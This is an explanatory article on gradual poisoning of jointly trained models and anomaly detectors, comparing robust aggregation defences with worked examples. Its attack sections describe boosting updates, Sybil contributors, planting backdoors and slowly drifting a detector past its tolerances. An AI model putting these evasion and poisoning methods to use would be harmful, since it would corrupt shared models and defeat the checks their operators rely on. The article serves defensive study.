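# Gradual model poisoning in collaborative training and defences based on contributor diversity

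## How models are trained jointly and how contributions are checked

Gradual model poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model that many parties train together. The attacker joins the training and sends contributions that each pass inspection but all push the model slightly in one direction, so the shift builds up over hundreds or thousands of rounds. Most research concerns federated learning, which *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed for training on data that never leaves people's phones. By 2019, Google was using it in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple was using it for keyboard suggestions and to recognise "Hey Siri" (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, 2019). Hospitals and companies can also use it to learn from records they are not allowed to share.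 Strangers who pool their computers to train a language model over the internet face many of the same risks. A contributor is any party that sends updates to the shared model, whether a phone, a hospital or a volunteer's machine.

### One round of federated averaging

A server holds the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters, written $w_t$ in round $t$. It picks a random set $S_t$ of the available contributors and sends them the model. Each contributor then trains on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest), moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, and repeats this for one or more passes over its data. Contributor $k$ ends up with slightly different parameters $w_{t+1}^k$ and returns the difference, its update:

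$$\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$$

The server combines the updates and applies the result to the model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples that contributor $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over the selected contributors. An aggregation rule is a function that turns a round's updates into one change to the model, and this one is a weighted average. Averaging works in part because all the selected contributors start the round from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models that had different random starting points and got a bad model. When the two models had the same starting point, their average had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone.

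According to Avent and colleagues, a typical project that trains a model on phones selects 50 to 5,000 devices per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Projects between organisations have perhaps 2 to 100 contributors, most of which take part in every round.

The weighted average does not limit how much one contributor can influence the shared model. If ten contributors hold equal amounts of data, each has a weight of one tenth, and an attacker can cancel that weight by multiplying its update by ten. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tested this with small pictures of clothing. One malicious contributor trained its model to label a particular sandal as a sneaker and multiplied the resulting update by ten. After the third round, the shared model made that mistake with high confidence but remained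 accurate on other pictures. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a more general proof that no linear combination of updates can withstand even one Byzantine contributor, meaning one that may send anything.

Crude boosting can be detected, however. The malicious contributor's own model scored far worse on held-out pictures than the shared model, so testing it on the server would have exposed the attack, but many servers may not run such tests. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, examined 14 federated learning platforms and found no security guarantee for 11 of them. Most of the commercial platforms still rely on plain averaging.

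### Training without a server

Contributors can also train without a server. In peer-to-peer training, each peer is linked to a few others. In each round, every peer trains its model locally and then averages its parameters with those of its neighbours. Each peer has its own model, and in a well-designed network these models gradually converge.

The main change for security is who checks the updates. A server can compare every update in a round, but a peer has only the small sample its neighbours send, and an attacker with several links to that peer can supply a large part of the sample. *PoCQ* (2026), a design for this setting, has each peer judge a neighbour against the few updates it already holds and publish the evidence, so that other peers can recompute or challenge the verdict.

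### Four checks and their tolerances

Whoever checks an update can use four kinds of test. Each has a tolerance, which is the range of updates it accepts in one round.

In the simplest test, the server compares the length of the update, $\|\Delta_k\|$, with a tolerance $\tau$. It can reject a longer update or clip it by shrinking it to length $\tau$. Clipping prevents tenfold boosting but does not change the update's direction.

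A second test measures how far an update lies from the others in the same round. In Bhagoji and colleagues' version, the server finds the smallest and largest distances between the suspect update and the rest, then the smallest and largest distances among the rest. It compares the suspect's largest distance with the others' smallest, and the suspect's smallest with the others' largest, and flags the update if either gap reaches a tolerance threshold $\kappa_t$. Robust aggregation rules such as the median build a similar comparison into the step that combines the updates.

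Direction needs a separate test, because two updates of equal length can point opposite ways. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the update and some reference $r$, such as the average of the other updates:

$$\cos(\Delta_k, r) = \frac{\Delta_k \cdot r}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|r\|}$$

The tolerance is the lowest cosine the server accepts. A minimum of 0.9 still allows an angle of about 26 degrees, and an update at that angle has a sideways component equal to 44 per cent of its length. *PoCQ* combines a directional test with a size test for each layer of the network.

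The last test measures an update's effect. The server adds the update to the current model, runs the result on held-out examples, and checks whether the loss (the numerical measure of the model's error) has gone up. The tolerance is the largest rise in loss, or fall in accuracy, that the server accepts. This is the only one of the four tests that measures what an update does, but it requires someone to hold suitable data, and federated learning was meant to avoid collecting such data. It also misses any effect that the held-out examples do not measure. *Accuracy is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on attacks through image colours, reports that the heatmaps showing which parts of an image a prediction is based on grew steadily worse between rounds 20 and 50, while the paper's measure of preserved predictions stayed above 95 per cent.

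All of this depends on the server being able to see individual updates. Secure aggregation, a privacy protocol that *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes, prevents this. Each pair of contributors adds random masks that cancel in the total, so the server learns only the sum of the updates. It therefore cannot apply the four tests to single updates directly, although Avent and colleagues point to cryptographic proofs that could let a contributor show that its update is within a size limit without revealing it.

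### Why honest updates differ

Honest updates differ from one another, mainly because of heterogeneity, the degree to which honest contributors' data differ. If honest updates were alike, a server could catch far more attacks by setting every tolerance close to zero. Avent and colleagues distinguish several forms of heterogeneity. People write the same words with different strokes. Kangaroos appear almost only in photographs from Australia or from zoos. Parked cars look different under snow. Two users may label the same sentence differently because they disagree about its tone, and some contributors hold much more data than others. The mix of contributors also changes during training, since phones tend to qualify to take part at night, when they are idle and charging, and night falls at different times in different places.

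Identical data would not remove the differences, because each contributor trains on random batches. Take two contributors $i$ and $j$ that each compute one gradient, $g_i$ and $g_j$, at the same model from independently drawn batches. Let $F_i$ be the average loss over all of contributor $i$'s data and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance that comes from the choice of batch. The expected squared distance between the two gradients is then

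$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i - g_j\|^2 = \|\nabla F_i - \nabla F_j\|^2 + \sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2$$

The first term, heterogeneity, is zero when contributors have the same data, while the other two remain. Larger batches shrink them, but as long as contributors sample their data, a check has to accept some distance between honest updates.

Setting a tolerance is therefore a trade-off. Bhagoji and colleagues note that, in the accuracy test, a large threshold misses anomalous updates and an overly small one flags honest contributors. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) simulated 12 vendors over 80 rounds. In rounds without an attack, its validator rejected 2.5 per cent of honest updates and gave reduced weight to another 6.1 per cent. It can also hold back a vendor whose data have changed for a real reason, such as a heatwave. The percentages come from synthetic data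 and a single system, so they will not carry over elsewhere. However, contributors with unusual data are often the ones an operator most wants to include, and a check loose enough to accept their updates also leaves room for an attacker. *GuardFed* likewise notes that the natural divergence of honest updates can mask small, stealthy perturbations.

### What the attacker wants and can do

An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy in general. A targeted attack is meant to cause errors only on chosen inputs, such as the one sandal above. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger. For example, the attacker teaches the model that a small mark in a picture means "bird", and later adds the mark to any picture that it wants the model to misread. Many authors use "targeted" and "backdoor" interchangeably, and the boundary with untargeted attacks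 is not sharp either, since an attack may spoil the model for everyone except a small group.

An attacker can produce a malicious update by poisoning its training data and then training as instructed, or it can write the update directly. Writing the update directly is at least as powerful, because poisoned data also reach the server only as an update. Bhagoji and colleagues found that mislabelled data were ineffective in their setting, even with about as many mislabelled examples as there were examples in a contributor's whole dataset.

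The attacker also needs contributors, and can either compromise real ones, for instance by breaking into their phones, or register false identities, known as Sybils, if the system admits newcomers. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares the two in an experiment with 3,400 genuine contributors and a limit on update size, where each compromised contributor costs about 100 dollars and each fake about 1 dollar. When the attacker controlled 5 per cent of contributors, compromised ones cost 17,000 dollars and reduced the model's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, while fakes cost 179 dollars and reduced it by 1.4. At 30 per cent, fakes cost 1,458 dollars and reduced accuracy by 17 points. At these prices, open registration is a bigger problem than insecure phones, because a compromised contributor cost about a hundred times as much as a fake one but did nowhere near a hundred times the damage.

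These percentages are attacker shares, the fraction of contributors that the attacker controls, and researchers disagree about which values are plausible. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) criticised the literature for assuming shares that would not occur in real systems. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of attacks that need 20 to 50 per cent, and add that random selection makes these attacks even harder. They calculate that if the server picks 10 of 100 contributors each round, an attacker must control 71 to have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least four of its own picked. (The exact number is 69, since the server does not pick the same contributor twice in one round.) They also calculate that a contributor with a one-in-ten chance of selection each round has only a 0.001 per cent chance of being picked five rounds in a row.

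Both calculations apply only to attacks that need the attacker to be well represented in particular rounds. An attacker who controls ten of the hundred contributors has an average of one in each round, and the probability that at least one is present in each of five successive rounds is about 13 per cent. An attack that works by accumulation does not need successive rounds, because it can build up over whichever rounds include the attacker's contributors. A large population does limit such an attack, because a single device among hundreds of millions of phones may take part once or never, whereas a malicious hospital in a group of ten can take part in every round.

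The attacker sees the shared model whenever the server selects one of its contributors. By comparing successive versions, it can judge how far its earlier updates have moved the model and adjust the next ones. It also knows the data and updates of the contributors it controls. It is more doubtful whether the attacker sees honest contributors' updates. *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of poisoning by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), lists several well-known attacks that rely on these updates, for example to calculate their mean and spread. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical, because an attacker that waits for the slowest honest contributor risks missing its own upload deadline. This objection is weaker in peer-to-peer training, where neighbours routinely send one another their parameters.

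### From one update to many

Suppose the attacker's contributors have a fraction $a$ of the weight in every round and each of their updates is within the size limit $\tau$. In one round they can move the model by at most $a\tau$. If they always push in the same direction, the total displacement they cause over $T$ rounds, called drift, can reach $aT\tau$. With 5 per cent of the weight and 1,000 rounds, that is $50\tau$, or fifty times the largest update the server would accept. A server that checks each round separately might still find no update out of range.

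That figure is an upper limit, because honest contributors can undo some of the drift. They begin each round from the displaced model, and where the displacement has raised the loss on their data, their gradients point back towards where the model was. How much of the drift they undo depends on the direction the attacker has chosen, how often the attacker takes part and whether the honest data are relevant to the behaviour in question. Accepted updates can add up to a harmful change even if each one is nearly harmless.

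## Gradual poisoning of anomaly detectors: the first results

Researchers first studied this kind of accumulation in anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it. Normal activity changes over time, so a detector trained only once would raise more and more false alarms. Operators therefore retrain it regularly on recent data, and anyone who can add to those data can influence what the detector treats as normal. The attacker's task is much the same as in collaborative training, even though no group trains the model together, because the attacker supplies part of the training data and has to keep each piece within a tolerance.

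### Boiling frogs in a backbone network

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector that monitors a backbone network, the kind that carries traffic over long distances. The attacker aimed to hide a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. The data came from Abilene, a backbone with 12 sites, and recorded the traffic on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

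The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, partly because a single flow crosses several links, so four directions are enough to describe most of the normal variation in the 54 numbers. Let $y$ be the traffic on the 54 links in one interval, measured from its average, and let the columns of the matrix $P$ be the four directions. The part of the traffic that these directions do not explain is the residual:

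$$e = y - PP^{\top}y$$

The detector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a statistical threshold.

A flood along one route would usually leave a large residual. To avoid this, an attacker who controls one site sends junk traffic, or chaff, along the same route during the week before. The chaff has to vary a lot, because PCA's directions are those in which traffic varies most. With enough variation, the four directions rotate towards that route. After the detector retrains on that week's data, much of the flood lies in a direction that counts as normal, so the residual stays small.

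On clean data, the detector missed 4 per cent of attacks. That rate doubled when the attacker added enough chaff to raise traffic on the links along the poisoned route by an average of 4 per cent, and it reached 24 per cent when traffic rose by 10 per cent. Adding more chaff when the attacker's own site was busier than usual worked better than switching a fixed amount on and off at random.

Those figures come from a single week of poisoning. In the "boiling frog" attack, the attacker adds a little more chaff each week. By the second week, the detector has already learned from the first week's chaff, so the next increase looks small. With traffic growing by 5 per cent a week, the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of evading detection after three weeks. If that growth compounds, it totals about 16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the one-week attack. Some of the increase in the chance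 of evasion, from 24 to 50 per cent, may therefore come from the extra volume rather than the slow pace.

Using more principal components did not protect the detector. Part of the problem is that variance squares every deviation, so a few large bursts can outweigh many ordinary fluctuations. Robust forms of PCA use measures of spread that are less sensitive to extreme values, and Rubinstein and colleagues named them as the next defence to test. A year later, in *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) showed that three poisoning schemes could substantially increase an attacker's chance of evading the PCA detector, and developed a robust replacement for it.

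### Small lies about network coordinates

Also in 2009, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, applied the idea to a system without a central server. File-sharing programs need to know which other computers respond quickly, but measuring the delay between every pair would take too long. A system called Vivaldi gives each computer, or node, a position in an imaginary space, so that the distance between two positions predicts how long a message takes to travel there and back. Each node regularly asks some others for their positions and times their replies. It then moves its own position closer to the other node's if the predicted time was too long, or further away if the predicted time was too short.

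A malicious node can disrupt this by reporting random positions. Earlier researchers had therefore added two filters, one that compares a report with past reports and one that checks how much has changed since the last report. Both measure deviation relative to the usual spread of the data. A node ignores any report that fails either filter and leaves it out of the history used for later checks, but does not permanently block the sender.

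The frog-boiling attacker moves its reported position a small amount each time, for example from (120, 100) to (120.5, 100.5), always towards the same distant target. The report passes both filters and the victim moves slightly. The false position also enters the victim's history, so the next false position looks less unusual.

Chan-Tin and colleagues ran the attack on about 400 nodes of PlanetLab, a research network. Without attackers, the median relative error in the predicted travel times was about 0.12. When 11 per cent of nodes were malicious, it reached 0.25 after 500 minutes. An attack using random positions had caused an error of 0.23 in the same time on a network without filters, so the filters gave no protection against the slower attack. After 1,000 minutes, the error was above 0.5 even with 5 per cent of nodes malicious. Steps of one or two milliseconds took about four hours to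 have a visible effect, while steps of five or ten milliseconds took about two hours.

The victims never reached the attacker's target, because they still accepted reports from honest nodes, which pulled them back. The outcome depended on whether the malicious nodes pulled harder. Malicious nodes could also easily become a victim's neighbours. If 10 per cent of nodes are malicious, a victim that picks 32 neighbours at random has about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one malicious node.

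Network conditions vary so much that the filters have to base their tolerance on recent reports, some of which come from the attacker. Small, consistent false reports can therefore gradually shift a reference that is updated from accepted data. The same would apply to a server that set its tolerance from the updates it had accepted in recent rounds. Chan-Tin and colleagues expected the attack to work equally well against another defence, which predicts a node's next position from its past movement, but they did not test this.

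### How much data it takes to move a centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much data an attacker needs for a much simpler detector. This detector stores the average of its training data, called the centre $c$, and accepts a new point $x$ if it lies within a fixed radius $r$:

$$\|x-c\| \le r$$

The detector starts from clean data. Accepted points move the centre, while a point outside the radius triggers an alarm and leaves the centre unchanged. The attacker knows the detector and its data, and can add points but not change existing ones. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain that they keep the radius fixed partly because the attacker could also poison an adjustable radius.

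Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept a point $A$ that is currently outside the radius. Let $c_0$ be the original centre, $c_i$ the centre after $i$ new points, and $a$ a direction of length one pointing from $c_0$ to $A$. The attacker's progress is

$$D_i = \frac{(c_i-c_0)\cdot a}{r}$$

$D_i$ is measured in radii, so $D_i = 1$ means that the centre has moved by one radius. If $A$ starts 0.2 radii outside the boundary, the detector accepts it once $D_i$ reaches 0.2. The attacker moves the centre fastest by placing each new point on the boundary, at $c_i + ra$, because the detector would flag any point further out.

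How quickly this works depends on how long the detector remembers old data. If it started with $n$ points and keeps everything, each new point has less influence than the one before:

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \le \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The attacker therefore needs at least $n(e^{D}-1)$ points to reach a displacement of $D$. Nelson and Joseph had already shown in 2006 that the effort grows exponentially in this case, and Kloft and Laskov gave another proof.

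A detector that never discounts old data adapts more and more slowly to real changes, which defeats the purpose of retraining. The alternative is to give every new point the same weight, $1/n$, so that the influence of older data fades. Each attack point then moves the centre by the same distance, so $D_i = i/n$. With $n = 1{,}000$, the two detectors compare as follows.

| Displacement in radii | Attack points needed if the detector keeps all data | Attack points needed if each new point has weight 1/1,000 |
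|---|---:|---:|
| 0.18 | about 200 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 | about 19,090 | 3,000 |

If a detector has a long memory, an attacker needs far more poisoned points to displace it by a large distance, but hardly any more to displace it by a small one, which can be enough. Kloft and Laskov measured how far 20 kinds of web attack lay outside the boundary of a detector trained on real web requests. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii.

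They also tested a detector that stores a fixed number of points and replaces the nearest neighbour of each new one. This should preserve the variety of the stored data and make the centre harder to drag away, but in simulations the centre still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions. In high dimensions, this detector was less secure than the simple one in the right-hand column. On real web traffic, each of the 20 attacks needed to overwrite at most 35 per cent of the training points to succeed.

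### When honest data limit the movement

So far, the attacker has supplied every new point. Now suppose that it supplies only a fraction $\nu$ and that the rest are honest points whose average is still the original centre. On average, an attack point moves the centre forward by $1/n$ of a radius, while an honest point moves it back by $D_i/n$. The expected displacement after one more point is

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{i+1}] = \mathbb{E}[D_i] + \frac{\nu}{n} - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[D_i]$$

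The further the centre has moved, the harder the honest points pull it back. The two forces balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, so the expected displacement can never exceed

$$D_{\max} = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii. If $n = 1{,}000$, the centre covers 95 per cent of that distance after about 3,150 new points, of which about 160 are malicious, and further poisoning achieves almost nothing. With $\nu = 0.5$, the limit is one full radius. An attacker with 5 per cent of the data would fall just short of the closest of the 20 web attacks, while one with half the data could hide all of them. To succeed, the attacker needs a share of at least $D/(1+D)$, which is between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent for these attacks. When Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack that needed 15.2 per cent, it failed with 14 per cent of the data and succeeded with 16 per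 cent.

This protects much better than a long memory because the attacker cannot overcome it by waiting. In joint training, by contrast, the upper limit on drift grows with every round because it does not account for the pull of honest contributors.

The formula limits only the average displacement, so a detector with a small $n$ can move further by chance. It also depends on the strong assumption that honest data stays centred on the same place, even though operators retrain detectors because normal activity changes.

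A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the detector accepts every honest point, however far the centre has moved. This is reasonable for a shift of 0.053 radii but not for one of a full radius. If honest points were spread evenly over a disc that originally matched the accepted region, moving the centre by one radius would leave 61 per cent of them outside. An attacker that sent half of all points would then supply about 72 per cent of the accepted ones. The accepted honest points would also be the ones nearest the attacker's target, so they would pull the centre back less. The figure of one radius for $\nu = 0.5$ is therefore not a safe limit for a detector that rejects honest points.

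Kloft and Laskov deal with this by monitoring false alarms. If the share of honest points that the detector rejects rises above a limit $\alpha$, the operator restores a safe earlier version and stops retraining for a while. For honest data spread symmetrically around the centre, the expected displacement is then at most

$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\nu = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.005$, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. However, the operator needs a reliable way to measure the false alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, perhaps for a day, and estimating the rate before retraining on it.

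### A detector that was harder to poison

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about detectors in industrial plants. They studied autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal sensor readings reconstructs similar readings accurately and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. The attacker controls some of the sensors and might want to report a low water level in a full tank so that it overflows. To get the detector to accept that false reading, the attacker first sends others that gradually approach it. The detector retrains only on readings that did not trigger an alarm, and the attack counts as a success only if neither the final false reading nor normal readings trigger one.

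The attacker had two ways to choose its false readings. One moved them gradually towards the target, taking smaller steps whenever an alarm went off. The other worked backwards through the training process to calculate how changing a reading would affect the trained network. In an early test on an artificial wave that varied between −1 and 1, the step-by-step method could hide deviations of up to 0.4, but only by adding more poisoned samples than the original training set contained. When the detector examined short overlapping stretches of the signal, as plant detectors usually do, neither method could hide a significant rise above the wave's normal maximum. Such rises are often the most useful to an attacker because they make the plant's controller react.

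Kravchik and Shabtai then used recordings of ten sensor attacks on a small water treatment plant in Singapore. They scaled each sensor's normal range to run from 0 to 1 and shrank the attacks, since the originals were too large to hide. Six attacks still failed when they went only 0.25 beyond the normal range. The other four succeeded at 0.35 to 0.55 beyond it, but one of these needed no poisoning because the detector's error on it was already below the alarm threshold. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped three of the four, and halving the threshold stopped the last. Larger training sets needed more poison, so using a training set only ten times as long as the attack should have helped the attacker.

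One likely reason is that the readings in a plant depend on one another. A false water level must be consistent with the flow into and out of the tank, and each extra sensor makes this harder. The network was also small, so the attacker could not easily change how it treated the false reading without also changing how it treated normal ones. The centre in Kloft and Laskov's detector has no such internal structure and can move in any direction.

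An attack may exist even if two methods fail to find it. Later the same year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) described the same two methods as effective on both artificial and real plant data. The earlier result is therefore better evidence that more sensors and tighter thresholds make poisoning difficult than that autoencoders are immune to it.

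Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, added a simulated chemical plant and found that the controllers' responses to false readings can also weaken the attack or make the poisoning easier to detect. Tests on recorded data miss this effect because the rest of a recording does not change when the attacker alters a reading.

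## Robust aggregation within one round

The detectors in the previous section compared each new piece of data with what they had already learned. A server in joint training can also compare a round's updates with one another and replace the average with a rule that gives outliers less influence. Most such rules are memoryless, meaning they use only the current round's updates and ignore what each contributor sent earlier.

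To compare the rules, suppose that seven contributors each send an update consisting of a single number. Six are honest and send 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.2, which average 1.0. The seventh is malicious. The server does not know which contributor is malicious, but assumes there is at most one. Below, $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ is the number of Byzantine contributors the server prepares for, so here $n = 7$ and $f = 1$.

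With a plain average, the attacker can choose the result. The honest updates add up to 6, so to make the average of all seven equal to $z$, the attacker sends

$$x = 7z - 6$$

If it sends −13, the average is −1, and the model moves as far in the wrong direction as the honest contributors would have moved it in the right one. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), which introduced the rule Krum, proves the earlier result for all linear combinations.

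### Rules that limit size or work on one coordinate at a time

Norm clipping shortens any update that is longer than a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\Delta_k' = \Delta_k \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)$$

With $\tau = 2.5$, the attacker's −13 becomes −2.5 and the average is 0.5. The rule keeps every update, scaled down if necessary, and has no fixed limit on the share of attackers, but $f$ attackers can still contribute up to $f\tau/n$ to the average. It takes little computation, since the server measures each update only once. *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) describes a system called RoFL that uses cryptographic proofs to enforce a size limit on encrypted updates. Choosing $\tau$ is difficult because honest updates change in size during training.

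The coordinate-wise median needs no such threshold. For each parameter, the server sorts the values it received and takes the middle one. In the example that is 0.9, and it would still be 0.9 if the attacker sent minus one million. The median withstands any attacker share below one half, but it uses very little of what honest contributors sent.

The trimmed mean uses more. For each parameter $j$, the server discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. If $x_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value, the result is

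$$\mathrm{TM}_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(i),j}$$

Here the server drops −13 and 2.2, and the other five values average 0.76. The trimmed mean also works for any attacker share below one half. But it always discards honest values along with malicious ones, and in this example dropping the honest 2.2 lowers the result.

Aggregating each parameter separately can produce an update unlike any that a contributor sent. If three honest contributors send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the average is one third in every coordinate, but the coordinate-wise median is zero everywhere, so the model does not change.

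### Rules that compare whole updates

The geometric median avoids this problem by looking for the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\mathrm{GM} = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|v-x_i\|$$

The geometric median of the three updates above is one third in every coordinate. For single numbers it equals the ordinary median, so the seven updates again give 0.9. No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server has to approximate it in repeated steps. The rule withstands an attacker share below one half because an extreme update has no more influence on the result than one slightly to the side.

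Krum selects one of the updates. It gives each update $x_i$ a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, and chooses the update with the lowest score:

$$s(x_i)=\sum_{j \in N_i}\|x_i-x_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. In the example, each update has four. The update 0.9 has a score of 0.63, just ahead of 0.6 with 0.66, while −13 has a score of about 748. Krum therefore returns 0.9. The original version needs $2f+2<n$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) counts one more neighbour, which raises the limit to just under half.

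A server could instead search for the most compact group of $n-f$ updates, but with 100 contributors and 10 attackers there are about 17 trillion groups to consider. Krum needs only the distances between pairs of updates, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of contributors. A round with 5,000 phones has about 12.5 million pairs.

Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m=n-f=6$, it leaves out only the update of −13 and recovers the honest average of 1.0. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), practitioners usually prefer Multi-Krum to Krum.

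An update can be close to the honest ones overall and still have a large error in a single parameter. If two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, they are about 10 apart. An attacker could send the honest average with one parameter changed by 5, which is 500 times the usual difference, and still be only about 8.7 from a typical honest update. To prevent this, Bulyan adds a second step after Krum. It first uses Krum to choose $n-2f$ updates, removing each one from the pool before choosing the next. Then, for each parameter, it averages the $n-4f$ chosen values closest to their median. If the server simply takes the five updates with the lowest Krum scores in the example, it keeps 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The median is 0.9, and the three values nearest to it average 1.0. Bulyan needs $n \ge 4f+3$, so it can withstand malicious contributors only if they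 make up less than a quarter of the group, and it needs at least seven contributors to withstand one.

### Rules that use a trusted reference or a cluster

FLTrust gives the server a small, clean dataset of its own. In every round, the server trains on this dataset just as a contributor would and obtains a reference update $g_0$. Each contributor's update $g_i$ then receives a trust score, the cosine of its angle to the reference, with negative values set to zero. The server rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

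$$g = \frac{\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad T_i=\max\big(0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\big)$$

An update at 60 degrees to the reference gets half the weight of one that points the same way, and an update at more than 90 degrees gets none. Single numbers have only two directions, so FLTrust gives −13 no weight and returns the server's own update. Because its reference does not depend on the contributors, FLTrust can in principle work even when most of them are malicious. It requires one comparison per contributor plus the server's own training.

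The defence then depends on the server's data, and honest contributors whom those data do not represent lose influence. Raynal and Troncoso prove a related result for checks that measure an update's effect on data. Participants whose data are good enough to recognise malicious updates have little to gain from collaborating, while those who could learn the most cannot reliably judge the updates they receive.

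FLAME, a defence against backdoors, has three steps. The server first groups the updates by the angles between them and keeps a cluster that contains more than half of them. It then clips each remaining update to the median length, and finally adds random noise to the model to weaken any remaining backdoor. In the example, the first step removes −13, which points the opposite way, and the second shortens 1.1 and 2.2 to 1.0, so the average before noise is 0.78. More noise weakens the backdoor further but makes the model less accurate. The server again has to compare every pair of updates, and the method needs an honest majority.

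The table below adds a case where the attacker copies the honest contributor that sent 0.2. It also shows how the computation grows with $n$ and the number of parameters $d$. For the geometric median, $\epsilon$ is the required precision. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the growth rates for the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and both forms of Krum.

| Rule | Result if attacker sends −13 | Result if attacker copies 0.2 | Attackers withstood | Cost per round |
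|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.00 | 0.89 | none | $dn$ |
| Norm clipping, $\tau=2.5$ | 0.50 | 0.89 | no fixed limit, but influence grows with share | $dn$ |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.90 | 0.90 | under 1/2 | $dn$ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.76 | 0.76 | under 1/2 | $dn\log n$ |
| Geometric median | 0.90 | 0.90 | under 1/2 | $dn+d/\epsilon^2$ |
| Krum | 0.90 | 0.60 | $f<(n-2)/2$ | $dn^2$ |
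| Multi-Krum, $m=6$ | 1.00 | 0.67 | $f<(n-2)/2$ | $dn^2$ |
| Bulyan | 1.00 | 1.00 | $f\le(n-3)/4$ | $dn^2$ |
| FLTrust | server's own update | server's own update | depends on the server's data | $dn$ plus training |
| FLAME, before noise | 0.78 | 0.66 | under 1/2 | $dn^2$ |

Copying a real update does more damage to Krum and Multi-Krum than sending an absurd one. With two updates at 0.2, the lower end looks more crowded, so Krum's choice moves to 0.6 and Multi-Krum discards the honest 2.2. The plain average does better than both. Bulyan's perfect score is partly luck, because the middle values in this example happen to average 1.0.

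### A common definition of robustness

To compare rules in general, Allouah and colleagues ask how far a rule $F$ can end up from the honest average. They call it $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ updates and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\|F(x_1,\ldots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the group. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the group's variance. The condition has to hold for every possible group because the server does not know which contributors are honest. If all the honest updates are identical, a robust rule must return exactly that update. Norm clipping with a fixed $\tau$ fails this test. With six honest updates of 1.0 and an attacker at −13, it still returns 0.5.

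A smaller $\kappa$ means a stronger guarantee. The table gives the smallest $\kappa$ any rule could achieve, followed by proven upper bounds on $\kappa$ for five rules. The figures for Krum and Multi-Krum follow from the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues, and the others follow from the formulas of Allouah and colleagues.

| Rule | $\kappa$ with 1 attacker in 100 | $\kappa$ with 10 attackers in 100 |
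|---|---:|---:|
| Minimum for any rule | 0.010 | 0.125 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.062 | 0.84 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$ | 1.33 | 2.62 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Krum | 5.89 | 6.56 |

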